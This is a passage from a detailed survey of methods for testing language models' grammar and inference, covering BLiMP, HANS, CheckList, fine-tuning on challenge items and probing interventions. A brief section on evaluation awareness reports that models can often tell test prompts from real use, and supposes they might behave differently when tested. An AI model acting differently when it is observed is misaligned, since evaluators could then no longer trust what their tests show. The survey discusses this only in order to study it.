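| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than / \*at most six guys. | 53.5 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
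| Islands | Which bikes is John fixing? / \*Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2 | 46.6 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| **All 12 phenomena** | | **61.2** | **69.8** | **81.5** | **88.6** |

The human figures are individual judgements, not majority votes. GPT-2 matched people on some kinds of agreement but was well behind them on quantifiers and *islands* (parts of a sentence from which a question word cannot move). The 5-gram model's low scores indicate that a model cannot solve most of the set from nearby word combinations alone.

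GPT-2 scored 89.0 per cent on subject-verb agreement overall, but its accuracy fell by 22 points when a distractor of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb. Such distractors lowered the recurrent network's accuracy by 20 points and Transformer-XL's by only 5.

BLiMP can also expose a misleading success by testing both directions of a contrast. In "Brett knew what many waiters find", "what" is correct because "find" has no object. If "find" had an object, "that" would be correct. Every model did fairly well when "that" was the right answer and failed when "what" was. A general preference for "that" would produce the same pattern, so Warstadt and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions about a concept from a single group of items.

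They also retrained two of the models on text samples of different sizes. As the recurrent network's training text grew from 125,000 tokens to 64 million, its average perplexity on other text fell from 595 to 53. Accuracy on reflexive agreement improved quickly over this range, but accuracy on islands and polarity items hardly improved, a difference that could not be seen from perplexity alone. By contrast, overall accuracy varied by only about a point among four sizes of GPT-2 trained on the same text.

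### Translation, inference and everyday software testing

The comparison of probabilities also works for translation. Sennrich (2017) took correct translations and changed one detail, such as the gender of an article or the number of a verb, to create *contrastive translation pairs*. A system passes if it gives the correct translation $y^{+}$ a higher probability than the altered one, given the source sentence $x$:

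$$p(y^{+} \mid x) > p(y^{-} \mid x)$$

Sennrich used simple editing rules to produce nearly 100,000 pairs of translations for five types of error, including agreement, polarity and the spelling of names in another alphabet. Systems that wrote their output character by character were better at spelling these names than systems that used larger word pieces, but worse at agreement. An overall translation score would have combined the two effects. The test does not show what a system would write on its own, since the researcher supplies both translations.

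In *natural language inference*, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models relied on shortcuts for this task, and built a set called HANS to test three of them:

- *Lexical overlap*: assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This fails for "The girl was helped by the boy" and "The girl helped the boy".
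- *Subsequence*: assume that it implies any unbroken string of its words. This fails for "The boy near the girl smiled" and "The girl smiled".
- *Constituent*: assume that it implies any complete phrase or clause inside it. This fails for "If the boy smiled, the girl left" and "The boy smiled".

The templates generated 30,000 examples. Each shortcut gives the right answer in half of its examples and the wrong answer in the other half. After training on a standard inference collection, BERT scored about 84 per cent on that collection's own test. On HANS, it was nearly always right where the shortcuts worked, but where they failed it scored far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A score that far below chance suggests that the model was consistently applying a wrong rule rather than guessing. Other researchers have since retrained models on challenge items to find out whether the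 training data caused such failures.

Ribeiro and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned the idea into a general testing procedure called CheckList, which they modelled on software testing. Its user fills in a grid. The rows are capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation or recognising names, and the columns are types of test. This is how one might fill in part of it for a system that classifies reviews as positive or negative:

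| Capability | Minimum functionality: simple cases with known answers | Invariance: a change that should not matter | Directional expectation: a change with a known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "The food was not good" should be negative | Replace "wasn't" with "was not" | Adding "I would not go back" should not make the review more positive |
| Names | "Anna loved it" should be positive | Replace "Anna" with "Maria" | (often none) |

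Invariance and directional tests need no correct label for the original sentence, so researchers can run them on large amounts of unlabelled text. In a study with practitioners, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people who did not. This supports using CheckList to find faults, but unlike BLiMP, it is not a fixed set of items with a score that researchers can compare across models.

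### Scores in 2025 and 2026

On English agreement, current models are close to the maximum. Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 models on MultiBLiMP, a set of 128,321 pairs in 101 languages. To avoid cases like the Turkish one, they used annotated corpora to count how often subjects and verbs agree in each language and word order, and discarded conditions where agreement was clearly not obligatory. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, with languages grouped by how common they are in text from the web:

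| Model | Least common 60% of languages | Next 30% | Most common 10% | English | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 81.1 | 93.9 | 97.8 | 99.0 | 90.2 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 78.3 | 96.3 | 98.0 | 98.6 | 90.2 |
| The same, after training for chat | 73.1 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 96.0 | 85.8 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 74.4 | 84.6 | 92.5 | 99.5 | 82.7 |

The model with the highest English score in the table has the lowest average, so English results are a poor predictor of results in other languages. Training for chat lowered accuracy by about three points across the models, after controlling for size and family. Larger models did better overall, whereas larger versions of GPT-2 did not do better on BLiMP.

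Small models can also do well. The Goldfish models each learn a single language from at most one gigabyte of text. On the 70 languages they cover, they averaged 93.8 per cent, compared with 93.2 for Gemma and 92.6 for Llama. In 14 languages, a Goldfish model was significantly better than every other model. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) cites the Goldfish scores as a sign that MultiBLiMP is fairly simple.

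Jumelet and colleagues also found that distractors of the opposite number reduced the margin between the two log-probabilities, as in the earlier studies, but distance between subject and verb did not. The margin also shrank when the correct verb form had more tokens than the wrong one. Some apparent grammatical errors may therefore come from how a model's tokenizer divides words, especially in languages whose words it splits into many pieces.

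Polarity items were hard for GPT-2, and outside English they are still harder for models than agreement. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) has 12,866 pairs in 33 languages, made by editing sentences that were mostly natural, for example by removing the negation from "She does not drink milk anymore". The twelve multilingual models compared all scored above 98 per cent in English, but averaged 77.7 in Icelandic and 84.3 in Slovak. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters did best, averaging 97.9 per cent across the languages. The six models that could be compared on both BLiMPPI and MultiBLiMP averaged 89.7 per cent on the first and 94.4 on the second in the 28 languages the sets share.

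A 5-gram model averaged 63.2 per cent on BLiMPPI. The multilingual models averaged 94.5 per cent on the pairs that the 5-gram model got right and 87.7 per cent on the pairs it got wrong. This gap was 13.1 points for the smallest Gemma model and 2.8 for the largest. Smaller models may still rely partly on common word sequences, although the pairs that a 5-gram model gets wrong also tend to have more words between the negation and the polarity item.

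Native speakers checked a sample of BLiMPPI in 17 languages, and in 9.6 per cent of their judgements (30 per cent in English) they found that a sentence pair lacked the intended contrast. A third of each sample consisted of the pairs on which models had most strongly preferred the wrong sentence, so these rates do not estimate the error rate of the whole set. Güven and colleagues then corrected or removed the faulty pairs, which would otherwise have led them to count many sensible preferences as mistakes.

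Challenge sets for a single language can go into more detail. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (2026) covers a case-marking system that English lacks. It also cites a comparison of Swahili, Hindi and Basque in which models did best on Hindi, the best represented of the three in their training data. Some phenomena remain difficult even in a language with plenty of text, such as Japanese. *Copy First, Translate Later* reports that models scored as low as 17 per cent on parts of JBLiMP, a Japanese challenge set, that involve long-distance relations.

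The models in the MultiBLiMP and BLiMPPI studies all have publicly available weights and at most 70 billion parameters. When a service returns only text, researchers can ask the model which sentence is acceptable, but they disagree about whether its answers measure the same thing as probabilities.

### From two choices to a scale

A minimal pair forces a choice between two options, even when the difference between them is slight. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, extends the comparison to ratings from 1 to 5 or 1 to 9. The prompt describes a task and a scale and stops just before the rating. Katz then measures the *surprisal* of each possible rating $s$ in the context $c$, which is its negative log-probability:

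$$\mathcal{S}(s \mid c) = -\log p(s \mid c)$$

The model's answer is the rating with the lowest surprisal, and the spread of probability over the ratings indicates how uncertain the model is. If the probabilities of the ratings 1 to 5 are 0.02, 0.05, 0.13, 0.50 and 0.30, the answer is 4, with a surprisal of one bit. The *entropy*, or average surprisal, is about 1.73 bits. It would be 2.32 bits if all five ratings were equally likely and zero if the model were certain.

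Katz applied the method to four tasks outside grammar, including identifying causal statements and figurative language. The rating with the lowest surprisal was usually close to the expected one, and entropy tended to be higher for ambiguous items. The method avoids the computation needed to generate text and keeps information about uncertainty that a single written answer would leave out.

It also provides less control than a minimal pair. A model may assign higher probability to certain digits whatever the question, and may divide its probability between "4" and "four". Katz kept the prompt format consistent to limit such effects, but did not correct for the model's prior preference among the digits. A low surprisal for "4" could therefore partly reflect how often people choose 4 on rating scales.

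## What passing or failing a challenge set does and does not show

Suppose a model predicts that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor. The model may be unable to learn how word order affects meaning, or its training examples may never have required it to use word order. Belinkov and colleagues point to three papers from 2019 that try to distinguish between these explanations.

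### Fine-tuning on a few challenge items

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, took models that had failed a challenge set and *fine-tuned* them on a small number of its items, which means that they continued the training with those items. They then tested each model again, both on the ordinary test set and on challenge items that it had not seen. They distinguish three outcomes:

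- The model does well on both tests. It could learn what the challenge set requires, so the original training data probably lacked suitable examples.
- Neither score changes. The model could not adapt even with some exposure, which points to a weakness in the model.
- The score on the ordinary test falls, whether or not the challenge score rises. The two sets of examples conflict in some way, perhaps because one contains an accidental cue that the other lacks.

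They tried this on six challenge sets. Five test natural language inference, and the sixth, Adversarial SQuAD, tests whether a model can answer questions about a passage.

| Challenge set | What makes the items hard | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" follows the second sentence | Gap almost closed, ordinary score kept |
| Negation | "and false is not true" follows the second sentence | Gap almost closed, ordinary score kept |
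| Spelling errors | Misspelt words | Little change in either score |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" follows the first sentence five times | Little change in either score |
| Numerical reasoning | Quantities that the model must compare | Gap closed, ordinary score fell |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading sentence at the end of the passage | About 60 per cent of the gap closed, ordinary score fell |

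On the word overlap and negation sets, one model closed over 90 per cent of the gap between its two scores with only 100 examples, less than 0.03 per cent of the number in its original training set.

The same model closed the whole gap in numerical reasoning with 100 examples, which is suspiciously few for learning arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could correctly label over 80 per cent of these items. For instance, 35 per cent of the items had "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95 per cent of those were labelled "neutral", meaning that the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second. In Adversarial SQuAD, the misleading sentence always came last, so a model could learn to ignore it. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) addresses this risk of overfitting to the challenge set and proposes changes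 to the method for question answering.

The word overlap result is open to a similar doubt, even though the ordinary score did not fall, because the model may just have learned to ignore the phrase "and true is true". The length mismatch set also gives little evidence of a weakness in the better of the two inference models, which initially scored only 2.5 points lower on it.

Later users of the method have also seen the third outcome. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports that fine-tuning a table-reasoning model on 100 to 300 altered examples improved its performance on altered examples but worsened it on the original test sets.

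### Learning the set or learning the phenomenon

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) argue in *Diversify Your Datasets* that a model can learn a challenge set without learning the phenomenon the set is meant to test. So for each of two phenomena, they fine-tuned BERT on one kind of item and tested it on another.

One challenge set tested the *dative alternation*, the choice between "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". Before fine-tuning, BERT recognised 99.9 per cent of the valid inferences but only 2.3 per cent of the contradictions, because it nearly always answered that one sentence implied the other when they shared most of their words. After fine-tuning on up to 4,000 examples, its accuracy on contradictions rose to about 90 per cent, and it did equally well with verbs that were new to it. But it did worse on long, complex sentences when it was trained on short, simple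 ones instead of complex ones.

The other phenomenon was the comparison of numbers. For example, "The marriage lasted more than 7 years" implies that it lasted more than 2. BERT learned this after about 10,000 examples, so the weakness would lie in the original training data according to Liu and colleagues' method. Rozen and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT only on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299. Accuracy stayed below 70 per cent even after 20,000 examples and seemed to have stopped rising. They suggest that the model had mostly memorised pairs of numbers, and conclude that the weakness lies in the model.

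The amount of fine-tuning matters too. A researcher who had stopped after a few hundred examples might have blamed the model from the start.

### When a test is fair

It is debatable whether a model should be able to compare 60 with 70 if its examples stopped at 49. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, offer a formal standard. They imagine a very simple learner that already knows in what order to combine the parts of an example. At each step it only memorises which inputs gave which output. A training set is *fair* if this learner could solve the whole task from it. That is guaranteed if the training set $D$ shows every step $a$ with every input $i$ that the step can receive:

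$$\forall a \;\; \forall i \;\; \exists x \in D : \text{step } a \text{ receives input } i \text{ when computing the answer for } x$$

Their small example uses sentences of the form "if A, then B", which in logic are false only when A is true and B is false. B is a truth value to which the learner first applies either "not" or "same", which leaves it as it is. There are eight such sentences, and these four are enough for training:

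| Training sentence | B after the first step | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| If true, then same(false) | false | false |
| If true, then not(false) | true | true |
| If false, then not(true) | false | true |
| If false, then same(true) | true | true |

The learner has now seen "not" and "same" with both truth values, and "if" with all four combinations. It has never seen "if true, then not(true)", but it can look up that not(true) is false and that "if true, then false" is false.

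Geiger and colleagues then built a much larger test of the same kind, using artificial sentences with quantifiers, negation, adjectives and adverbs. The training set contained 500,000 of the more than $10^{26}$ possible examples. The simple learner solved the task perfectly. Four standard neural networks scored between 47 and 54 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing among the three labels. One scored 98.4 per cent on its training examples but 52.5 on the test. A network that combined the two sentences step by step, following the structure of the task, reached 90.3 per cent.

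Missing training data cannot explain these failures, so they are better evidence about the networks than an ordinary failed challenge set. However, the networks were small and trained from scratch, unlike pretrained transformers. They also received the correct answers to intermediate steps during training, which language models normally do not.

By this standard, Rozen and colleagues' test on new numbers is unfair if one counts only the fine-tuning examples, because the simple learner would have no entry for 60 or 70. But BERT's training before fine-tuning included many other numbers, and nobody checked which comparisons it included.

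Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, argue that the standard is too strict. They agree that a test that meets it is fair, but argue that a test can be fair without meeting it. People readily understand sentences whose subject has a structure they have never encountered in that position, and Moisio and colleagues think researchers can reasonably expect the same of a model.

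In COGS, small transformers learn to translate English sentences into logical formulas. Phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training but as subjects in the test, as in "The pizza in the oven burned". Jabbar and colleagues (2025) call this task ill-posed, partly because pretrained models whose earlier training data included the structure had no trouble with it. Moisio and colleagues reply that this shows only that the task is hard.

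A transformer trained on the original data scored zero. When the researchers added another kind of noun phrase ("a man painting the spaceship") to the training data as both subject and object, accuracy rose to 32.0 per cent but varied widely between training runs. When they added it only as a subject, accuracy was 0.2 per cent. They infer that the model has to see different noun phrases in the same positions before it treats them as one category. Neither version of the training data contained the tested combination. A test can therefore be unfair by Geiger and colleagues' definition without being impossible, and a score of zero may result more from a lack of variety in the training data than from the transformer itself.

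### The same model, trained a hundred times

Failure can also depend on chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times on the same inference examples. On the ordinary test, all 100 versions scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On the HANS sentences that swap subject and object, such as the pair about the doctor and the lawyer, their scores ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 per cent.

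*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) explains that the runs differed only in the starting values of the small classifier on top of BERT and in the random order of the training examples. It also cites later work that divided the 100 versions by their HANS scores and found that the better and worse groups lay in separate regions of parameter values. Training could move a model from one region to the other only by passing through values that fit the data less well. Both regions fit the ordinary examples about equally well, so those examples do not push a model towards the better one.

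A score from a single run is therefore weak evidence about what BERT can learn. Two researchers with identical code and data could have published opposite conclusions. But even the best run was not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the variation does not refute the claim that BERT mostly relied on shortcuts.

Minimal pairs avoid this problem when researchers score them directly from a pretrained model's probabilities, because this requires no fine-tuning. Differences between pretraining runs could still matter, and these are harder to study because few groups can afford to train a large model several times.

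### What a pass can hide

Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021) note in *Structural Persistence in Language Models* that both probing and minimal pairs occasionally produce false positives. They add that the strength of evidence from minimal pairs depends on which alternative explanations the researcher considered, which is a matter of judgement.

Templates can introduce shortcuts that nobody planned, such as the rule about "more than" in the numerical reasoning set, which came from the way a program generated the items. Baselines such as BLiMP's 5-gram model help detect shortcuts, but a low baseline score rules out only those that the baseline can use.

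Sets may also use too few words. Newman and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, separate two questions that agreement tests tend to mix. One is whether a model can choose the right form of any verb in a given sentence. The other is whether it puts most of its probability on correct forms, even if it does so for only some verbs. Suppose a model assigns these made-up probabilities after "The boy by the boats":

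| Verb | Correct form | Wrong form |
|---|---|---|
| is / are | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| looks / look | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| rows / row | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| whittles / whittle | 0.00002 | 0.00005 |

A researcher who tests only "is" and "are" will record a pass. If every verb counts equally, the model gets two out of four right, or 50 per cent. But 91 per cent of the probability it gives these eight forms falls on correct ones, so it would rarely make a mistake with them when generating text. Newman and colleagues found that the usual tests overestimate how well models handle arbitrary verbs, and that models score up to 40 per cent better on verbs to which they assign high probability in the context.

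The 50 per cent matters more to someone who wants to know whether a model has learned a general rule, while the 91 per cent matters more to someone who wants to use its output. Sinclair and colleagues adopted part of this approach in their tests, measuring the effect on each sentence with ten different preceding sentences instead of one.

A translation system can also pass a contrastive test by giving the correct translation a probability of $10^{-12}$ and the altered one $10^{-13}$, yet produce neither when it translates. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, show that such tests can produce false positives, and warn against assuming that they predict a system's behaviour in general. They recommend building the pairs from machine-generated text, because a translation system in use continues its own earlier words, while in most contrastive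 tests it continues words that a person wrote.

### Probabilities or direct questions

A researcher can ask a model, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct?" instead of comparing probabilities. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) used such questions in *Systematic testing of three Language Models* and found low accuracy, unstable answers and a tendency to say yes. They concluded that the models did not reliably distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

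Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested models both by asking them questions about language and by reading their probabilities directly. The models generally did worse on the questions, and their answers agreed less with the probabilities as the questions moved further from ordinary next-word prediction. Hu and Levy argue that answering such questions is a separate ability, so a model that answers incorrectly may still have learned the grammar.

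If a model tends to say yes, whether it passes can depend on how its answers are scored. Suppose it is asked whether sentences are grammatical, and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 for "The boy by the boats is smiling" and 0.70 for the version with "are". It answers yes both times, so it is wrong about the second sentence. But a researcher who compared the two probabilities would count the pair as a pass, because the correct sentence has the higher one.

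*Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu et al., 2024) compared the probabilities that models assigned to the sentences in Dentella's materials. Models scored highly and also matched finer differences in how acceptable people found the sentences. This undermines the claim that the models could not distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but it does not show that they can answer correctly when asked whether a sentence is grammatical.

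In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026) are sceptical of language models as theories of grammar. They also distrust direct questions to a model, because the answer depends on the wording of the prompt and on the chat interface, and they know of no reason to think that the answer reveals any internal notion of correctness. Unlike Hu and Levy, they do not think that probabilities solve the problem.

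### Does a higher probability indicate grammar?

Ziv and colleagues build on Chomsky's point that a sentence can be grammatical but unlikely, or ungrammatical but likely. "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" is grammatical but hard to understand, while people sometimes make agreement errors such as "The keys to the cabinet is on the table." A language model gives only likelihoods, so on this view its scores cannot show whether it distinguishes an error from a rare but grammatical sentence.

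Ziv and colleagues also object to the criterion for passing, which they call "extremely lenient". A model passes a minimal pair even if it only slightly prefers the grammatical sentence. It can also give an ungrammatical sentence a higher probability than an unrelated grammatical one without lowering its score. They still use the method themselves, comparing the probabilities of a critical word after identical beginnings. They think it can be informative where more likely sentences are mostly also more acceptable.

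Hu and colleagues (2026) defend the method in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* In a simplified version of their argument, a writer first decides on a message $m$ and then puts it into words. The probability of a sentence $S$ is then roughly

$$p(S) \approx p(m)\, p(S \mid m).$$

The two sentences of a good minimal pair express the same message, so $p(m)$ cancels out when one compares them:

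$$\log p(S^{+}) - \log p(S^{-}) \approx \log p(S^{+} \mid m) - \log p(S^{-} \mid m)$$

The remaining difference depends on how often writers would put this message in each form. If they make few mistakes, it mostly reflects grammar. For unrelated sentences $p(m)$ does not cancel, as these made-up log-probabilities illustrate:

| | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| The boy by the boats is / are smiling. | −30 | −33 |
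| Those narwhals come / comes from Tuktoyaktuk. | −45 | −48 |

The model ranks both pairs correctly by the same margin, but it gives the ungrammatical sentence about the boy a higher probability than the grammatical one about narwhals. Even a model with perfect grammar would do this, because people write about boys more often than about narwhals. Hu and colleagues tested this account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As predicted, probability separated unpaired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences poorly, while differences in probability within pairs correlated with differences in human judgements.

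This is a good answer to the complaint about unrelated sentences, but it does not answer the complaint about tiny preferences. Researchers can partly address that one by reporting the size of the margin along with the share of passes. The argument is also weaker where writers often make mistakes. If many people write "The keys to the cabinet is", then $p(S^{-} \mid m)$ is not small, and a model trained on their text may learn the error along with the rule.

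*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* raises the further difficulty that, even when a minimal pair holds influences such as plausibility constant, it is unclear how they interact with grammar to produce the difference that remains. The paper cites a demonstration by Katzir (2023) in which a language model preferred a likely but ungrammatical continuation to a grammatical one.

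The two sides disagree mainly about what counts as knowledge of grammar, and less about the measurements. Both accept that the probability of a single sentence does not show whether it is grammatical. For Hu and colleagues, a consistent preference within well-matched pairs is evidence that the model has learned grammatical structure. Katzir and colleagues want the model to be able to distinguish what is correct from what is likely even when the two conflict, as people can when they notice their own mistake about the keys. Ziv and colleagues add that there is no reason to think more time or working memory would change how a model handles such sentences. Researchers can test that prediction on current models that write out their reasoning before they answer, but the test would again rely on direct questions.

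### Leaked items and recognised tests

Researchers usually publish their challenge sets online, where developers also collect training text. Ziv and colleagues list about 3.5 billion training tokens for BERT and about 9 trillion for the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Outsiders rarely have access to all of a recent model's training text, so they usually cannot check whether it contains a particular challenge set.

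How much a model gains from having seen test items in training depends on the design of the set. If both sentences of a minimal pair are in the training text, both become more probable, and the comparison between them may not change much. Prior exposure helps more with pairs made by altering a sentence from the web, because the model may have seen only the correct version. It helps most with questions that have published answers, because the model can memorise them.

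Liu and colleagues' models improved after little exposure, but the examples were repeated and came at the end of training, while a leaked set would be scattered among trillions of other tokens. A researcher who suspects a leak can generate new items from the same templates with different words and compare the scores. A large drop on the new items would suggest memorisation, provided the new words are about as common as the old ones.

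A model may also detect that it is taking a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with a human baseline of 0.92.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. The question "Is the following sentence grammatically correct?" gives a chat model an obvious cue to check the grammar, and the model may make errors in a letter that it would detect in the test. This is less likely when researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences of a minimal pair, because the model receives no question. Odd sentences built from templates could still resemble published test items, though. To find out whether a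 good score carries over to ordinary use, researchers can count the same kind of error in text that the model writes for other purposes.

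## Experiments that change a representation and watch the output

Even if a probe can recover "singular" from a model's hidden states and the model predicts "is" after "The boy by the boats", the model may not be using that information to predict the verb. To test whether it is, researchers change the part of the hidden state that the probe uses and check which verb the model then predicts. Most of these *interventions* use a probe to find the property and a behavioural test to measure the effect of changing it.

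### Information that a model does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode only what their task requires. They trained sentence encoders for natural language inference on data in which one property never varied. For tense, they kept only the pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, which left 69,652 of 392,702 training examples. Tense could not help a network decide whether one of these sentences implied the other. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of ordinary examples, and then probed both. These are the probe's accuracies for one recurrent network, in per cent, where guessing would give 50:

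| Property | Trained on ordinary examples | Trained on examples in which the property never varied |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on other text. When the networks started from random word vectors, the two accuracies for tense fell to 63.8 and 63.1 per cent, still above chance and still almost equal. The labels came from an automatic parser that matched the standard tense labels only 89 per cent of the time, so the controlled data probably still contained a little variation in tense.

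An artificial task avoids that problem. The task was to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b", and the researchers inserted "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although the letter was irrelevant to the task. The probe did worse on networks with smaller hidden states, which suggests that networks discard irrelevant information mainly when their capacity is limited.

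A network may encode information without using it, even when the task requires that information. In *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018), recurrent networks learned to restore missing suffixes in Basque. Even where a network predicted the wrong suffix, probes could largely recover the information needed for the right one.

### Nudging a hidden state

*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to connect a probe with the model's choice of verb. It used the recurrent language model that Gulordava and colleagues had tested on natural and nonsense sentences. The probes showed that errors often began at the subject, before any distractor had appeared. In sentences where the model later chose the wrong verb, the probes already had more trouble recovering the subject's number at that point. The researchers therefore edited the model's state at the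 subject.

They stopped the model after it had processed the subject, applied the probe, and changed the hidden state slightly to reduce the probe's error $L$:

$$h' = h - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}$$

The derivative gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, and $\eta$, which they set to 0.5, controls the size of the step. For a linear probe that gives "plural" the probability $p$ and learns by minimising cross-entropy, the formula becomes

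$$h' = h + \eta\,(z - p)\,w,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and $w$ contains the probe's weights. If the probe gives "boy" a 70 per cent probability of being plural, the edit subtracts $0.35w$ from the hidden state. If the probability is only 2 per cent, the edit subtracts $0.01w$. The model then processes the rest of the sentence as usual.

This edit raised the share of correct verbs from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent in natural sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent in nonsense sentences. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", for example, the model had given "suggest" a slightly higher score than "suggests" (−5.70 against −5.75). After the edit, "suggest" scored −6.44 and "suggests" −5.69, while the scores of the words between the subject and the verb hardly changed. The effect also spread to parts of the network that the researchers had not edited.

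Giulianelli and colleagues computed each edit using the correct answer for that sentence, so the higher scores don't measure what the model can do unaided. The improvement is good evidence that the direction found by the probe affects the verb the model predicts, because random damage to a hidden state would be unlikely to make the model more accurate.

### Direct and indirect effects

Researchers can also intervene without a probe by copying values from one run of a model into another. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) borrowed their framework for *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* from medical statistics. Suppose a drug causes headaches and patients take aspirin for them. The drug then affects the patients' health both directly and through the aspirin, which statisticians call a *mediator*. In a language model, changing the input corresponds to taking the drug, and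 the mediator is a component such as a single neuron (one of the numbers in a hidden state).

Their case study was gender bias in GPT-2. For an input $u$ such as "The nurse said that", they measured

$$y(u) = \frac{p(\text{he} \mid u)}{p(\text{she} \mid u)}.$$

In their worked example, this ratio was 0.14 for "nurse" and 13.1 for "man". The *total effect* of the change is the proportional increase, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. For a component $z$, they then defined two further effects:

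$$\text{direct effect} = \frac{y(\text{man},\ z \text{ as for nurse})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \frac{y(\text{nurse},\ z \text{ as for man})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1$$

The researchers averaged each effect over many sentences. The same calculation works for agreement. In this made-up example, the outcome is the probability of "are" divided by the probability of "is":

| Input | Value of the component | Ratio | Effect |
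|---|---|---|---|
| The boy by the boats | its own | 0.8 | |
| The boys by the boats | its own | 12.0 | total: 14 |
| The boys by the boats | copied from the "boy" run | 4.8 | direct: 5 |
| The boy by the boats | copied from the "boys" run | 4.0 | indirect: 4 |

The indirect effect of 4 comes from changing this component alone. The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect, and they do not here because the component and the rest of the network amplify each other. In GPT-2, the two effects did approximately add up to the total, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the network is not linear.

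They also looked at *attention heads*, the separate attention mechanisms that work side by side in each layer. The smallest standard GPT-2 has 144. On sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the continuation depends on whom "she" refers to, changing 10 heads had as much effect as changing all 144. The first six heads that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. For individual neurons and simpler sentences about professions, the strongest effects were in the word vectors and the first layer.

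A component's indirect effect shows that it influences the output, but not which property it encodes. Replacing "nurse" with "man", for example, changes the occupation as well as the gender. Testing one property requires an edit that targets that property.

### Removing a property by projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed such an edit, originally to remove gender from word vectors. A linear probe reads a hidden state only along the direction of its weights $w$. If one subtracts everything that lies along this direction, the probe has nothing left to read:

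$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

This operation is a *projection*. Take hidden states with only two numbers and a probe for grammatical number with $w = (2, 1)$, so that $\lVert w \rVert^2 = 5$. Suppose "boys" has the hidden state $(3, 1)$. Then $w \cdot h = 2 \times 3 + 1 \times 1 = 7$, and

$$h' = (3, 1) - \tfrac{7}{5}\,(2, 1) = (0.2, -0.4).$$

The probe now computes $2 \times 0.2 - 0.4 = 0$. If "boy" has the hidden state $(-1, -1)$, then $w \cdot h = -3$, and

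$$h' = (-1, -1) + \tfrac{3}{5}\,(2, 1) = (0.2, -0.4).$$

The two words end up at the same point because their hidden states differed only along $w$. In general, a projection preserves differences in every direction at right angles to $w$.

One projection is often not enough in a real model, since a newly trained probe may find the property along another direction. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore use *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which repeats the projection with a newly trained probe each time until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. After 35 rounds on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating words with male and female associations had fallen from 100 to 49.3 per cent. A classifier with one hidden layer still reached 85.0 per cent, so the vectors retained much information that a nonlinear classifier could use.

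### What BERT loses with each property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied INLP to a language model and measured the effect on its predictions. They removed one property at a time from BERT's last layer and then let BERT predict the words of the text. In the main experiment the words were visible in the input, so BERT normally got about 94 per cent of them right. As a control, the researchers removed an equal number of random directions. The results are in per cent, apart from the number of directions:

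| Property removed | Probe's accuracy before removal | Directions removed (of 768) | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
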